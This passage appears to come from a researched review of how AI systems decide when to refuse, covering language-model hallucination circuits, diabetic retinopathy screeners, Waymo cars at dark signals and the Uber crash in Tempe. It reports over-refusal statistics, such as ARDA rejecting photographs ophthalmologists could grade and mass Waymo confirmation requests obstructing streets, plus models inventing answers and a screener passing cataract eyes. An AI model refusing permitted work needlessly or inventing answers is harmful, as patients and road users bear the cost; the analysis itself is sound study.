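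The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but can't recall the fact in question. The name activates the known-entity features, they suppress the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer because nothing stops it. Anthropic found that such errors can also occur without any intervention. If the decision depended only on the name, there would be four cases:

| Name | Fact in question | Effect on the default | Result |
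|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | known | suppressed | right answer |
| familiar | unknown | suppressed | miss: an invented answer |
| unfamiliar, such as a misspelling | known under the usual spelling | not suppressed | false alarm |
| unfamiliar | unknown | not suppressed | right refusal |

The second row is the text version of a new class that looks familiar, which Anthropic observed. The third is the text version of a taught class that looks strange, and it is only a prediction from the mechanism. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

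Models also make up answers about names they can't have seen in training, so names are not the whole explanation. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented people and things, using 15 types of question, such as which instrument a person played. The models made up more answers for *linear* relations, those in which a linear transformation of the model's representation of the name roughly gives its representation of the answer. The correlation between linearity and the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models. Such a transformation produces some answer for any name, real or invented, so the model can generate a reply without having stored the fact.

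A signal about the answer might therefore work better than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that partly distinguished questions the model was about to answer correctly from those it was about to get wrong, with an AUROC of 73.2%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the models fail to abstain.

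*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures how far such information affects the decision. It calculates a margin from the model's activations at the end of the question, and the sign of this margin matched the model's choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions tended to have lower margins than answerable ones, but on average 27% of them still had margins on the answering side, with a range of 11% to 41% across models and datasets. Moving the cut-off could catch more of these questions, but the two groups overlap, so the model would also decline more questions it could have answered.

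## Field evidence from clinics and roads

Studies of systems in everyday use rarely show which kind of shift led to a refusal, because the inputs, unlike those in the tests described so far, aren't labelled as familiar, restyled or new. These studies can, however, measure the burden that refusals place on the people who have to deal with them, which benchmarks leave out.

### Eye screening in Thailand

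Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and the results can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a classifier that can in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied its use by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

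The system gave no diagnosis if a photograph fell below a set quality level. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* (2020).

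Poor lighting is covariate shift, because a dark photograph doesn't change whether the eye is diseased, though it can hide the disease. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that blurred or dark areas may obscure anatomy needed for a definite result, and that clinicians differ in which images they can read. So some refusals were justified by missing information, as in the almost black photographs in ImageNet-ES, while others were false alarms.

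In response, the team had eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records and then decide whether the patient needed to travel.

### Refusal rates in India and Germany

Google's system, under the name ARDA, has since screened more than 600,000 patients in southern India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), ophthalmologists regraded 4,537 of the photographs. ARDA had marked 947 (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists marked 596 (13.1%). So at least 351 (37%) of the photographs ARDA refused were ones the ophthalmologists could grade. The developers had set a strict quality threshold so that the diagnostic model would receive clearer images.

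ARDA refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudiness in the eye and pupils that didn't open fully may explain the difference, but they couldn't measure either because nobody had photographed the front of the eye.

Refusal rates also depend on the system. In *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran two commercial systems on the same photographs from a German diabetes centre, where staff did not use drops to widen the pupils. IDx-DR refused 438 of 1,716 patients (25.5%) because of image quality. RetCAD flagged the images of 120 patients (7.0%) but still gave each of them a score.

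IDx-DR detected 90.2% of cases of more than mild disease among the patients it could assess, but only 52.7% when patients without a result counted as undetected. In a screening programme, though, those patients would see a doctor. The next table assumes that a doctor examines everyone without a result and everyone whose result suggests more than mild disease:

| Reader | Patients without a result | Patients a doctor must examine | Severe cases missed |
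|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 571 | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 98 | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 98 | 766 | 2 |
| Ophthalmologist reading the photographs | 499 | 656 | 4 |

IDx-DR had no result for nearly two thirds of the patients it would send to a doctor. It was about as strict as ophthalmologists reading the photographs, who could grade only slightly more patients. At its standard threshold, RetCAD would send far fewer patients to a doctor but would miss 13 severe cases.

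When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the score at which RetCAD refers a patient, RetCAD missed no more cases of severe disease than IDx-DR and needed 134 fewer examinations. In this group, acting on weaker signs of disease worked at least as well as refusing poor photographs. The comparison favours RetCAD somewhat, because the team chose the lower score using the same patients.

### A system that refused too little

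*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem at a public clinic in Punjab, India. The system accepted photographs of 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, a clouding of the lens. The system refused only four of the 50, none of which had a cataract.

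A cataract can count as either kind of shift. For a retinopathy classifier, it is covariate shift, because the eye still either has retinopathy or doesn't, even if the cloudy lens hides the retina. But a cataract is also a disease that the system has no label for, which matters to the patient because a result of "no retinopathy" would leave it unreported.

In the same study, the clinic referred 64 patients because of signs of disease, but Duggal and colleagues could confirm only nine who followed the advice. They reached just 28 by telephone, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not going was the harvest season. Patients whom a cautious system refuses and refers to a doctor face the same obstacle, so some of them will get no diagnosis from either the software or a doctor.

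### Changed scans and untaught diseases

Screening programmes provide little evidence about diseases that a system was never trained to recognise. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on medical images in which researchers knew what had changed. These experiments tested detectors on collected images rather than in daily use, but they separate changes of appearance from changes of meaning.

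In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on chest X-rays of adults, all taken from back to front. A modified Mahalanobis score detected X-rays taken from other directions and X-rays of children well. In another study, of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph-node tissue, the Mahalanobis score worked well for every kind of change except new diseases. Experiments on skin images and on cross-sectional scans of the retina showed a similar pattern.

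One study in the survey offers an explanation. It found that the Mahalanobis score was much worse at detecting new classes in chest X-rays than in ordinary photographs, and that the features of different diseases overlapped more than those of different everyday objects. If the features of the diseases a model was trained on lie close together, those of a new disease can easily fall among them, much as dogs fell among cats in the small network that had never learned to tell them apart.

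These results agree with those of Gutbrod and colleagues, whose best detector on medical images mainly picked up changes of scanner. Warnings about scanner changes can be useful because medical AI often performs worse outside the clinics that supplied its data, as *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) notes.

Other detectors may be better at finding new diseases. One method in the survey, Deep Isolation Forests, repeatedly splits the training images at random values of their features. An unusual image tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Researchers tested it on eight types of skin lesion, leaving out each type in turn, and it beat the rival methods in five of the eight tests.

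Hong and colleagues also argue that medicine needs a third category. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise lung disease from chest X-rays. A low-contrast X-ray and a CT scan of the same patient both show a disease it learned, but in a changed form, so both count as covariate shift. The classifier may still read the X-ray correctly, but its answer for the CT scan would be meaningless. Hong and colleagues call a wrong type of scan or a wrong body part *contextual shift*, and would have the classifier always refuse it. This would settle how to categorise the CT scans in the COVID benchmark.

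### Waymo cars at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). A Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

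The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited for an answer in streets that were already congested. Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing, summarised by San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), that the surge also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

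Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. Cars hardly wait when ten requests arrive each minute, but at 40 a minute the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are in the queue, and the next car to join has to wait ten minutes.

Chow's rule compares the chance of an error with the harm done by refusing, and usually treats that harm as fixed. In San Francisco, the harm rose with the number of cars sending requests at the same time. Power cuts and fog affect many vehicles together, whereas the kangaroo in the review of 3D applications by Li and colleagues would probably stop only one. A developer who sets a refusal threshold using isolated cases can badly underestimate the harm done by refusals when conditions change for a whole fleet.

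Dark traffic signals fit neither kind of shift well. A dark signal is a familiar object in an unusual state, but the change is more than one of appearance because the correct response also changes. It is not a new class either, because the cars had a rule for it. The confirmation requests came from a protocol that Waymo had introduced as a precaution during early deployment, so the incident provides little evidence about how well OOD detectors work.

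Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. A camera image of one dark signal can't show whether the fault is local or affects a third of the city, so this information had to come from another source.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the system had classified her:

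| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the neighbouring lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
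| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system had a "pedestrian" label but never used it for her. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Even the correct label might not have been enough to predict her path, because the system didn't assign a destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have used her speed to predict her path if it had kept the "pedestrian" label long enough.

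This case is closest to covariate shift, since a person pushing a bicycle is still a pedestrian. But the label "other", which meant "unknown object", matters more here than the kind of shift. The system gave her this label at times, so it did detect that she fitted none of its classes. This made the car no more cautious, because the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

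The car had enough time to respond more cautiously. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour within Uber's limits on automatic braking. But a car that braked for every unknown object would also stop for many harmless ones.

To prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was the main safeguard in an emergency, but had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake even when braking can only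 make a collision less severe.

### Missing records of misses and causes

A refusal usually leaves a record, but a wrong acceptance looks like any other answer until somebody checks it or it causes harm. In Punjab, people found the system's 46 wrongly accepted eyes by regrading every photograph. The labels from Tempe became public because a woman died. If she had stepped out of the way, the same labelling errors might have gone unnoticed.

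Regular checks can miss rare cases. The team monitoring ARDA drew about 400 images at random each quarter. If one image in 1,000 showed a particular disease that ARDA hadn't been trained to detect, a sample of that size would have a 33% chance of including at least one. The ophthalmologists also graded the images only for diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina. Brant and colleagues did not exclude patients with other eye diseases, but they couldn't use these grades to count how often ARDA had passed an eye with another disease as healthy.

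Many studies also leave refusals out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies of eye screening excluded ungradable images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study from Liberia, likewise evaluates the system on gradable cases. Studies that do report a share of ungradable images may define it differently. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counts an image as ungradable if either of two reviewers thinks so, which gives a higher share than requiring both to agree.

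Studies also often combine the reasons for referral. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, of whom 2,412 (31.5%) needed a referral. That figure includes patients with signs of disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose photographs the system couldn't grade. Even a separate count of ungradable photographs would not show whether they resulted from a dim room, a cataract or a disease that the system had not been trained to recognize.
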